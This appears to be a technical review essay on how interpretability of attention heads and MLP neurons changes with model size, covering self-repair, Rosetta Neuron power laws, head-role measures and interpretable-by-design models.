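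Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Without self-repair, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of this happens because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the length of the stream vector before computing its logits. A helpful head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter and the divisor smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. Amplifying the stream by 2% raises that to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they stress that the figure is rough.

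Other self-repair comes from components that normally work against the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of MLP neurons often do this, and that the neurons differ between prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that heads can do it too, with two copy-suppression heads accounting for 39% of the self-repair after ablating three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Something similar may have happened in Chinchilla, where patching the two components with the largest direct effects changed the answer much less than those effects would predict. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of their patching results.

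Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. For some heads, the damage from removing them was not clearly related to their direct effect, and on some tokens the model did better without a head that had been helping. They argue that researchers can still find circuits because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Even a large error in their scores therefore rarely changes which heads belong in the circuit.

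That defence doesn't extend to counting ablations. Suppose two models each have 20 heads that each add 0.1 to a logit difference of 2. If the smaller model has no self-repair, it takes 16 ablations to remove 80% of the difference. If the larger model repairs 15% of each loss, it takes 19. If it repairs 25%, removing all 20 heads lowers the difference by only 1.5, short of the 1.6 needed. The larger model would seem to spread the task more widely even though the heads contribute equally in both. If self-repair weakened with size, larger models would seem to concentrate the task more than they do. Rushing and Nanda don't estimate how self-repair changes with size, so we don't know the direction of this error.

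The type of ablation also matters. Setting a head's output to zero changes the length of the residual stream vector more than replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text, and Rushing and Nanda recommend against zeroing. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. If Venkatesh zeroed values in both families, the counts include this effect, and its size may differ between them.

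Induction may be the safest task for comparing head counts across model sizes. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that models don't seem to repair induction heads or previous-token heads, whereas the repair of name-mover heads is well documented.

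## How do MLP neurons change as models grow?

As models grow, the number of neurons with a counterpart in an independently trained model rises, but their share of all neurons falls. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) fits power laws to the number of these neurons in language and vision models. These power laws are an explicit formula for how a population of components grows, whereas most results about attention heads are trends or counts from a few models.

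Neurons are also easier than heads to plot against model size, because each larger model in the Pythia suite has more neurons but not always more heads. The number of neurons rises from about 37,000 in the 160M model to 737,000 in the 12B model.

### Matching neurons between two models

Dravid and colleagues compared two language models by running the same text through both, using about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public dataset. Models can split text into tokens differently, so the researchers divided the text only at token boundaries that both models shared and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. They then computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

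Two neurons match if each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the most strongly correlated neuron in the other model. Suppose neuron u in model A correlates most strongly with neuron v in model B, at 0.6. If v correlates at 0.8 with another neuron in A, then u and v don't match. Matching neurons are called Rosetta Neurons, a term from earlier work on vision models.

The number of Rosetta Neurons therefore belongs to a pair of models, not to a single model. To get a curve, the researchers took two model families and paired models of similar size, such as Pythia 1.4B with OPT 1.3B (OPT is another open family). They then fitted

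R = c·n^α

where R is the number of matches and n is the average number of neurons in the two models. They did this by drawing the least-squares line through the points on a log-log plot. For vision, they paired models that analyse images with diffusion models, which generate them, and compared activations on 50,000 generated images.

The exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision, with R² values around 0.99. The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and the largest vision models had about 5 billion parameters and 600,000 neurons. Over the fiftyfold range of the language models, the exponents imply these changes:

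| Exponent | Number of Rosetta Neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times as many | falls to 14% of its former value |
| 0.6 | 10 times as many | falls to 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 times as many | falls to 31% |

The number of Rosetta Neurons grows more slowly with parameters than with total neurons. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the number of neurons but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. From Pythia 160M to 12B, parameters increase 75-fold and neurons only 20-fold, so an exponent of 0.6 in neurons corresponds to about 0.4 in parameters. A model with ten times the parameters would have about 2.6 times as many Rosetta Neurons.

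### Could the matches be due to chance?

The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could in principle produce many chance matches. Suppose two models have n neurons each and all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. A given pair matches if its correlation is the highest of the 2n − 1 in its row and column of the correlation table, which has a probability of 1/(2n − 1). There are n² pairs, so we would expect about n/2 matches, or half of all neurons. The number of chance matches would therefore grow in proportion to n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

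Dravid and colleagues ran two controls that rule this out. In untrained networks, they found few matches and no systematic growth with size. In trained networks, they shuffled the text positions for one of the two models, so that the correlations compared activations on unrelated words. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again without systematic growth. The number is probably so far below n/2 because real correlations aren't independent, and a few neurons can be the nearest neighbour of many others. The power law therefore depends on trained models responding similarly to the same inputs.

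The controls don't measure how close the matches are, since a weakly correlated pair counts as much as a nearly identical one. Repeating the fits with several minimum correlations would help. Dravid and colleagues instead tested a looser rule, in which each neuron only has to be among the other's k nearest neighbours. This rule gave more matches, but the exponents stayed well below 1.

The amount of text may also affect the exponent. For one pair of models with about 7 billion parameters each, the set of matches became more stable as the researchers used more text, and they chose 10 million tokens partly to save computation. If larger models need more text before their matches stabilize, using 10 million tokens for every pair would distort the fit.

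### Three to six points per curve

The longest of the five language curves, for Pythia and OPT, has six points. The one for OPT and Qwen2.5 has five, and the one for Pythia and GPT-2 has three. The other two, with three and four points, count only neurons that recur across three families. These are stricter tests of whether a neuron is shared, but they reuse the same models, so they are not independent evidence for the power law. Pythia 1.4B, for example, appears in four of the five curves. The five vision curves have three to five points each and also share models.

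An R² of 0.99 is weak evidence for a power law with so few points. With three pairs of models equally spaced on a log scale, for example, a single power law would fit with an R² of 0.99 even if the exponent fell from 0.7 between the first two pairs to 0.5 between the last two. Dravid and colleagues don't compare the power law with other formulas or use it to predict models left out of the fit, and they have no refits to show how much the count varies between seeds.

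It is much more certain that growth is sublinear than that any particular exponent is right. If Rosetta Neurons kept a constant share of all neurons, the largest language models would have 50 times as many as the smallest, but they have only 7 to 15 times as many. A measurement error large enough to explain that gap would probably have been noticed.

But in at least one family of vision models, DINOv3, the number of Rosetta Neurons doesn't rise steadily with size, although it does in the predecessor, DINOv2. The researchers suspect this is because DINOv3's training was changed to push its internal representations to keep some of the statistics they had earlier in training. If they are right, the law depends on how a model is trained and isn't a general property of large networks.

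### Features competing for neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a theory about features, the patterns in the data that a network represents. They assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so many features have to share neurons, which is known as superposition. Two networks can mix features differently, so a neuron with many features is unlikely to have a close counterpart in the other network. A neuron dominated by one important feature probably has a close counterpart, because the other network is likely to isolate that feature too.

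The theory assumes that when features are ranked by how much they help to reduce the loss, the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The isolation score s_r is defined for the neuron that best isolates feature r. It is the variance that the feature contributes to that neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else, so a score of 3 means that the feature supplies three quarters of the variance. If two networks isolate a feature equally well, the theory predicts a correlation of s_r/(1 + s_r) between the two neurons, or 0.75 for a score of 3.

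The theory treats training as a choice of isolation scores that maximises

w₁·log(1 + s₁) + w₂·log(1 + s₂) + …

where w_r is the importance of feature r and the scores can add up to at most a constant times the number of neurons, N. The logarithm comes from treating a neuron as a noisy reading of its feature. If the feature has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1/s, the uncertainty that remains after the reading has a variance of 1/(1 + s), and the predictive loss falls by ½·log(1 + s). Cleaning up a very noisy reading therefore helps more than perfecting a good one. The limit on the total comes from two further assumptions, that the total variance of the activations grows at most in proportion to N and that every neuron has some noise that nothing can remove.

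At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. This means that w_r/(1 + s_r) is the same for all of them, which gives

1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β

up to a cutoff rank r₀. Features beyond the cutoff get a score of 0. When r₀ is large, the scores add up to about r₀^β/(β − 1). Since this total is proportional to N, the cutoff r₀ must be proportional to N^(1/β).

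If a feature produces a Rosetta Neuron when its score is above a threshold τ, then all features up to rank r₀·(1 + τ)^(−1/β) produce one. The number of such features also grows as N^(1/β), which is sublinear because β is greater than 1. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

The table shows an example with β = 2 and a threshold of 3. The larger network has about 100 times as many neurons as the smaller one, which moves the cutoff from rank 100 to rank 1,000.

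| Rank of feature | Isolation score, smaller network | Isolation score, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 50 | 3 | 399 |
| 200 | 0 | 24 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first 50 features reach the threshold in the smaller network, and the first 500 do in the larger one. The features that were already isolated also become much cleaner, while the other neurons have to represent more and more features with little or no isolation. Dravid and colleagues call this polarization. Rosetta Neurons should become more selective as networks grow, but the other neurons should not.

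The theory doesn't predict the exponent, because β has been estimated only from the counts themselves. Under the quantization model, Pythia's loss implies that the frequency of skills falls as rank to the power −1.083. If the importance of features fell at the same rate, the number of Rosetta Neurons would grow with an exponent of 0.92. That fits the counts poorly, but it doesn't refute the theory, because importance may depend on more than frequency.

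Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks, and their matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents. But they generated the activations from the theory's isolation scores, so the simulation shows that the procedure can detect isolated features, not that training allocates neurons as the theory predicts.

### Do Rosetta Neurons become more selective?

The prediction about selectivity is easier to test. In language models, a neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Dravid and colleagues measured how closely this vector aligns with the output vector of each token in the vocabulary, then calculated the excess kurtosis of these alignments. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from the rest. If 50 of 50,000 tokens were ten standard deviations above an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, the excess kurtosis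 would be about 7.7.

In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same broad pattern.

For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As the vision models grew, GPT-5.4 judged more of the Rosetta Neurons to be monosemantic and fewer of the other neurons. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 used the 20 images to predict which of 10 new images would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

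Both measures are only proxies for monosemanticity, which concerns the inputs a neuron responds to. Kurtosis instead depends on which tokens the neuron promotes. Whether a neuron responds to one feature also depends on how broadly we define features. In an example from Dravid and colleagues, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if we count mammals and two if we count species. They therefore claim only relative trends.

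Dravid and colleagues found that the average selectivity of the other neurons fell as models grew. This is good evidence that larger models have a different distribution of selectivity, at least by these measures, because a smaller share of Rosetta Neurons could raise the average selectivity of both groups even if the distribution stayed the same. Suppose that selectivity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in models of every size, and that matching always picks the most selective neurons. If the share of Rosetta Neurons fell from 10% to 2%, their average selectivity would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. The average of the other neurons would also rise, from 0.45 to 0.49, because some fairly selective neurons would now be in that group.

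Rosetta Neurons also become more specialised. In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, code and mathematics make up a greater share of the texts that activate these neurons most, while random samples of other neurons show no such shift. One Rosetta Neuron in Pythia 6.9B responds to JavaScript. When the researchers used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, it achieved an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, but this compares only two neurons.

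### Neurons picked at random

Studies that don't select neurons in advance are less encouraging. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The units were MLP neurons in the two transformers and mostly channels of convolutional layers in the other models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and were then asked which of two new images activated it more.

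Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 random units from each model. People were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on larger models, or on models trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. They did slightly worse on two of the newer designs than on GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest model. The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most extreme examples available. When the researchers used somewhat less extreme ones for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply.

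The comparison between models also has a flaw. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out an answer by looking at the weakly activating images. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original study (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32's original score was further above its score in the repeated task. Small differences between the nine models are therefore unreliable, and the original study could easily have missed a modest effect of size.

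Colin and colleagues designed a different test, in which people click where they expect a feature to be active in a new image. They tested features extracted by sparse autoencoders (separate networks that break activations into a larger set of more selective features), so their results don't apply directly to neurons. The larger of two ordinary image classifiers scored 86 and the smaller scored 80. But four more recent models of the same design, about as large as the larger classifier, scored between 71 and 80. In this comparison, the type of training mattered at least as much as size.

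Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the test for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, just over 1,000, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

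Scores also fell as the researchers moved to larger models. In their class notes on the study, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the scores as plummeting. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, the method works poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

This doesn't necessarily mean that neurons in larger models are less coherent. The score also depends on the explainer, and more capable explainers got higher scores. A single short explanation also tends to miss some of a polysemantic neuron's meanings (*NeuronScope*, 2026). When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Much of what the layer represents may therefore be understandable only through combinations of neurons.

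### How both results can be right

A small group of neurons can become more interpretable while the average neuron becomes less so. In this invented example, the number of Rosetta Neurons grows with an exponent of 0.6.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Rosetta Neurons | 4,000 (10%) | 42,000 (2.1%) |
| Monosemantic share of Rosetta Neurons | 60% | 80% |
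| Monosemantic share of other neurons | 30% | 25% |
| Monosemantic share of all neurons | 33% | 26% |

Rosetta Neurons improve a lot, but they make up so little of the large model that the overall average follows the other neurons. If the share among the others rose from 30% to 32% instead of falling to 25%, the overall average would stay at 33%. The same improvement in Rosetta Neurons can therefore occur with a falling average, as in the OpenAI study, or a flat one, as in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. A random sample of 84 neurons would include about eight Rosetta Neurons from the small model and only two from the large one, so even a big improvement in them would be very hard to detect.

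This shows that the results are compatible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct. The vision studies barely overlap in size, since the largest model in the human tests has 89 million parameters and the smallest one Dravid and colleagues used has about 80 million. For language models, a direct test should be easy to run. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and Dravid and colleagues matched that model with Pythia 1.4B. If Rosetta Neurons are the interpretable minority, their explanations should score well above those of the other neurons in the same layers.

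## Do heads become easier to interpret as models grow or gain heads?

Nobody has shown that heads in ordinary language models become easier or harder to interpret as the models grow. In two comparisons of different models, the larger models' heads seem easier to interpret, but both results could come from how the researchers scored or counted heads. Adding heads can make each head's job clearer or less clear, depending on how many separate jobs there are. Formulas that relate interpretability to scale exist only for models built to be interpretable, and they describe an added module rather than heads.

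Researchers measure the interpretability of a head in four main ways.

| Measure | A head scores well if | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable attention pattern | A simple rule predicts where it attends | What it copies from there |
| Describable input-output mapping | The tokens it promotes have a clear relation to the token it reads | Where it attends, and anything that pairs of tokens can't express |
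| Number of roles | All its behaviours belong together | Roles outside the test |
| Attention entropy | It attends to only a few tokens | Why it attends to them |

Entropy is the easiest to compute. If a head gives weights a₁, a₂ and so on to the earlier tokens, the entropy is −(a₁·ln a₁ + a₂·ln a₂ + …). This is 0 if all attention goes to one token and 4.6 if it is spread evenly over 100. But a head that always attends to the first token has an entropy of 0 even if it does nothing useful. A head that averages over the whole text has the highest possible entropy and may still be easy to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes such a head in a model trained on Python code. The head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, and the model uses this average to determine how deeply nested a list is. So the fall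 in entropy that *The Dual-Stream Transformer* reports with more heads doesn't show that the heads became easier to understand.

Labels for attention patterns can also mislead. Voita and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. But a head can satisfy several rules of this kind at once. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested BERT's heads for several roles and found that, on average, 71% of the heads that tracked syntactic relations also counted as attending to nearby tokens. Related words are often neighbours, so one behaviour can get two labels. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses attention patterns to suggest hypotheses, which researchers still have to confirm by methods such as ablation.

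### Short programs for attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested how well short Python programs can imitate attention patterns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's strongest attention weights on simple stories and had it write a program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the first, a program that predicts 1 for the previous token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

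The average score rose with model size, from 69% in GPT-2 small to 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more heads, so each head can take on a narrower role. But the Llama model has fewer heads than TinyLlama (672 against 704), so this can't explain the rise from TinyLlama to Llama.

These averages use the best program for each head from a whole library. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, Claude had written that program for another head. Choosing from the library added 15 percentage points to the average in GPT-2 and 39 in TinyLlama. With the programs written for them, the heads would have averaged about 54% in GPT-2 and 35% in TinyLlama, and the larger model would have seemed harder to interpret. The paper also seems to say that each head was matched only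 with programs from its own model. That would mean 704 options for a TinyLlama head and 144 for a GPT-2 head, and the best program from a larger set will usually fit better.

Idle heads could also raise the average score. Many heads attend mostly to the first token (a pattern called an attention sink), often because they have nothing to contribute. If programs score 95% on idle heads and 60% on the rest, increasing the share of idle heads from 26% to 54% would raise the average from 69% to 79% without making any head easier to explain. TinyLlama shows signs of having idle heads. For roughly the first quarter of the heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced, deleting a head did no more harm than substituting its program.

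The programs do capture some of what other heads do. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. When the programs came from the wrong category, perplexity rose more than tenfold after only the first 5–10% of heads were replaced.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, study what a head writes instead of where it attends. Their method, MAPS, needs only the model's weights. For each head they compute

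M = E·W·U

where E turns tokens into vectors, W is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and U turns vectors into logits. The entry of M in row s and column t estimates how much the head raises the logit of token t when it attends to token s. In a head that maps countries to capitals, the entry for "France" and "Paris" would be high.

They tested heads for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to first letter and adjective to comparative. A head passes for a relation if, in at least 15% of the word pairs, the second word is among the tokens (usually the top ten) that the head promotes most in response to the first. GPT-2 had 43 country-capital pairs, so a head needs seven correct pairs to pass.

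This test is lenient, but heads rarely pass it by chance. In GPT-2 xl (1.5 billion parameters), 250 of the 1,200 heads passed for at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. The heads that pass also affect the model's answers. When Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, compared with 95% when they removed random heads.

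To find roles outside their list, they had GPT-4o describe each head from the 30 tokens that the head transforms most strongly and the five tokens that the head promotes most for each. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. In both models, it found patterns for 60% to 96% of the heads in each middle and upper layer, and for 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The two models differ in size but also come from different families, so their similar ranges are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

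The 62% is probably too high. When five people checked 272 of the heads, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed for 80% of them. In 87% of the remaining cases, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the checkers couldn't see. If those heads were representative, about 17% of all heads had a false description, and the true figure is nearer 47%. The low rates in early layers may also be due more to the method than to the heads. MAPS can detect only functions that pairs of tokens express, and early layers may compute intermediate features that don't correspond to any token.

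### Fewer roles per head, or fewer roles detected?

Elhelo and Geva made one comparison across model sizes. They grouped the relations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation) and found that, among heads that passed any test, the share with relations from more than one category was generally smaller in larger models. The table's number of matches per 100 heads comes from their counts for each relation, excluding heads that suppress a relation. A head that passes for two relations counts as two matches.

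| Model | Total heads | Head dimension | Matches per 100 heads | Heads with several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl (1.5B) | 1,200 | 64 | 36 | 38% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 1,024 | 80 | 25 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | 20 | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 128 | 17 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 128 | 4 | 11% |

The whole decline is between model families. Within Pythia the share stayed at 20%, though the larger model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Within Llama-3.1 it stayed at 11% over a ninefold increase in size, but Elhelo and Geva left out one step of their method for the 70B model, so the two Llama figures aren't fully comparable. The number of heads doesn't explain the decline either, since GPT-2 xl has more heads than Phi-2 or Pythia 6.9B.

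The share may be falling because the test finds fewer relations of any kind. Suppose each head has an independent 10% chance of passing for each of the four categories. Then 15% of the heads that pass for at least one category pass for several. If the chance drops to 5%, only 8% do. Matches per head fall by a factor of eight across the table. A head with two roles will also count as having one if only one is on the list. Fewer matches would also explain Llama-3.1 8B, which Elhelo and Geva treat as an exception to the trend because it has as few multi-category heads as the 70B model. They aren't the full explanation, however, because matches per head fell by almost half between the two Llama models and the share didn't change.

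### Heads with several unrelated roles

More open-ended methods find that heads with several roles are common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the attention layers of GPT-2 small. For each of the 144 heads, an annotator looked at the ten autoencoder features that the head contributes to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two different things.

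This criterion is strict. If every head had a single role and the annotator wrongly marked a fifth of the features as unrelated, only 11% of heads would have all ten marked as related. But more than half of the heads would have just one or two marked as unrelated, and only 8 of the 144 did. So most heads in this model are probably polysemantic, at least under a narrow definition of a role. One head that counted as polysemantic boosts words that suit the topic of the text. Whether it has one role or many depends on whether each topic counts as a separate role.

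The researchers confirmed one case without an autoencoder. Head 2 of layer 10 seemed both to copy numbers and to complete web addresses, and ablating it hurt performance on each task more than ablating any other head in the layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) had already described a successor head that also completes acronyms.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head with three unrelated behaviours in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger and more recent model. Earlier work had studied the head because it helps to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis, a tool for viewing a head's behaviour on ordinary text, showed that it also joins the parts of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour.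 Even simple descriptions like these can be incomplete. The head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, which was not apparent from its attention patterns.

Another head in the same model probably isn't polysemantic, although it seemed to be. It picks answers to multiple-choice questions and also acts on sentiment labels and on speakers in a dialogue. In each case it finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single, general role, but they checked only a handful of examples and couldn't define the role precisely enough to test it.

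A polysemantic head is less of a problem than a polysemantic neuron. A neuron can write only one vector, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head of dimension 128 can write in up to 128 independent directions, so it can use different ones for years and line breaks. By this argument, wider heads have room for more roles. In the MAPS results, the models with wider heads had fewer multi-category heads, but those models differ in so many other ways that this is hardly evidence against the argument.

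Heads may become harder to interpret as models get deeper, even if what they do stays simple. In a text about Zambia that mentions Ivory Coast, one head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a". This head detects places that don't belong together, and an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A reader couldn't have worked out this mechanism from the tokens alone. More layers give a model more chances to store information in this way, so we might expect attention patterns in deeper models to be less readable. Luger and colleagues did find the patterns of middle-layer heads less readable than those of early ones, but they didn't compare models of different depths.

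Some heads may not have a fixed set of roles to count. For each head, *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits a number that shows whether the head helps or harms a given task, and repeats the fit with several seeds. Across the tasks, 84% of heads helped or harmed performance in at least one fit, but only a small fraction did so in every fit. This suggests that what a head does for a task depends on which other heads are active.

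### Addition with two, three or four heads

We can isolate the effect of head count by comparing models that differ in little else. Quirke and Barez (2023) did this in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* with a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute carries before it reaches the digits to the right that produce them.

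Take 12,345 + 21,672 = 34,017. With three heads, the model finds the thousands digit of the answer as follows:

1. One head reads the thousands digits, 2 and 1, which add up to 3.
2. Another reads the hundreds digits, 3 and 6. They add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one.
3. The last head reads the tens digits, 4 and 7, which do produce a carry.
4. The MLP combines these results. The carry from the tens passes through the hundreds, so the thousands digit is 4 instead of 3.

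The heads therefore have to distinguish 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases. Quirke and Barez think the MLP memorises the answer to each one, though they haven't tested this. They did test the heads' roles by ablation. On questions without carries, ablating the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

The model also learned the task with two heads or four, but the heads were harder to interpret. With two heads, a single head attended to several pairs of digits, apparently because it had to do more than one subtask. With four heads, two had identical attention patterns, and ablating either one raised the loss, so they seemed to share a subtask. Quirke and Barez studied the three-head model because it separated the subtasks most clearly.

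This model was easier to interpret with three heads than with two or four. Its interpretability depended on whether the number of heads matched the number of subtasks. The evidence for two and four heads is mostly visual and comes from a toy model with one simple task. A second three-head model with a different seed and a slightly different answer format learned essentially the same algorithm, but the paper doesn't report such a check for the other head counts.

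If the same principle holds in language models, the effect of size depends on whether subtasks or heads increase faster in number. In the quantization model, the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters. From Pythia 70M to 12B, parameters increase about 170-fold and heads 30-fold, so the 12B model would have nearly six times as many skills per head, and we would expect its heads to be more polysemantic. This estimate is rough, because MLPs implement many skills and heads in the 12B model have twice the dimension, but it predicts the opposite of the trend that Elhelo and Geva report.

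### Models built to be interpretable

The closest thing to a scaling law for interpretability comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They add a module between the last transformer layer and the output, which splits the final residual stream vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines concepts with human-readable labels, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The second part, u, combines unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. Logits are a linear function of h, so each logit is the exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

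Madsen and colleagues measured four properties:

- Concept loss is the module's error in predicting which labelled concepts are present in a passage.
- Independence loss is the overlap between the information in k and u.
- Concept contribution is the fraction of the logits' total magnitude that comes from k and u.
- Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label.

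They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models (which fill in masked tokens) over three orders of magnitude of compute, C, and fitted each property with

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

All four properties improved with compute in both kinds of model, with R² values between 0.49 and 0.75. A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. Madsen and colleagues used both formulas to predict the properties of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that they had left out of the fits.

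| Property | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Studies of heads and neurons rarely include a test like this. Most of the predictions are close, except those for independence loss. Madsen and colleagues point out that this loss was better than the compute formula predicted, but it was much worse than the other formula predicted. The other formula's prediction was further off, even though that formula had fitted the small diffusion models far better (R² of 0.94 against 0.75).

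The measured value is an imperfect test of either formula. Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to changes in the training schedule. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, partly to correct this. The measured model's reported token count includes those tokens, so the measured value might have been worse without the extra training.

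We should also expect most of these properties to improve, because training directly reduces the concept loss, the independence loss and the leftover ε. The improvement in alignment is more interesting, because training doesn't directly reward it. Alignment improved mainly with the number of training tokens, whereas the two losses improved mainly with the number of parameters. These results don't show whether heads became easier to interpret. The module sits after all the heads, so we could know exactly which concepts produced a prediction without knowing how any head helped to compute them.

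Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers by forcing most weights to zero throughout the model, including in its heads. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task and counted its edges, the nonzero weights connecting its parts. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

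Some of these circuits contain heads with a clear function. For example, one model uses two neurons and a head to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. The head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, using one query-key dimension and one value dimension. The two neurons and two dimensions have 41 connections in total, but the circuit uses only 9, so they probably serve other purposes too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia 70M.

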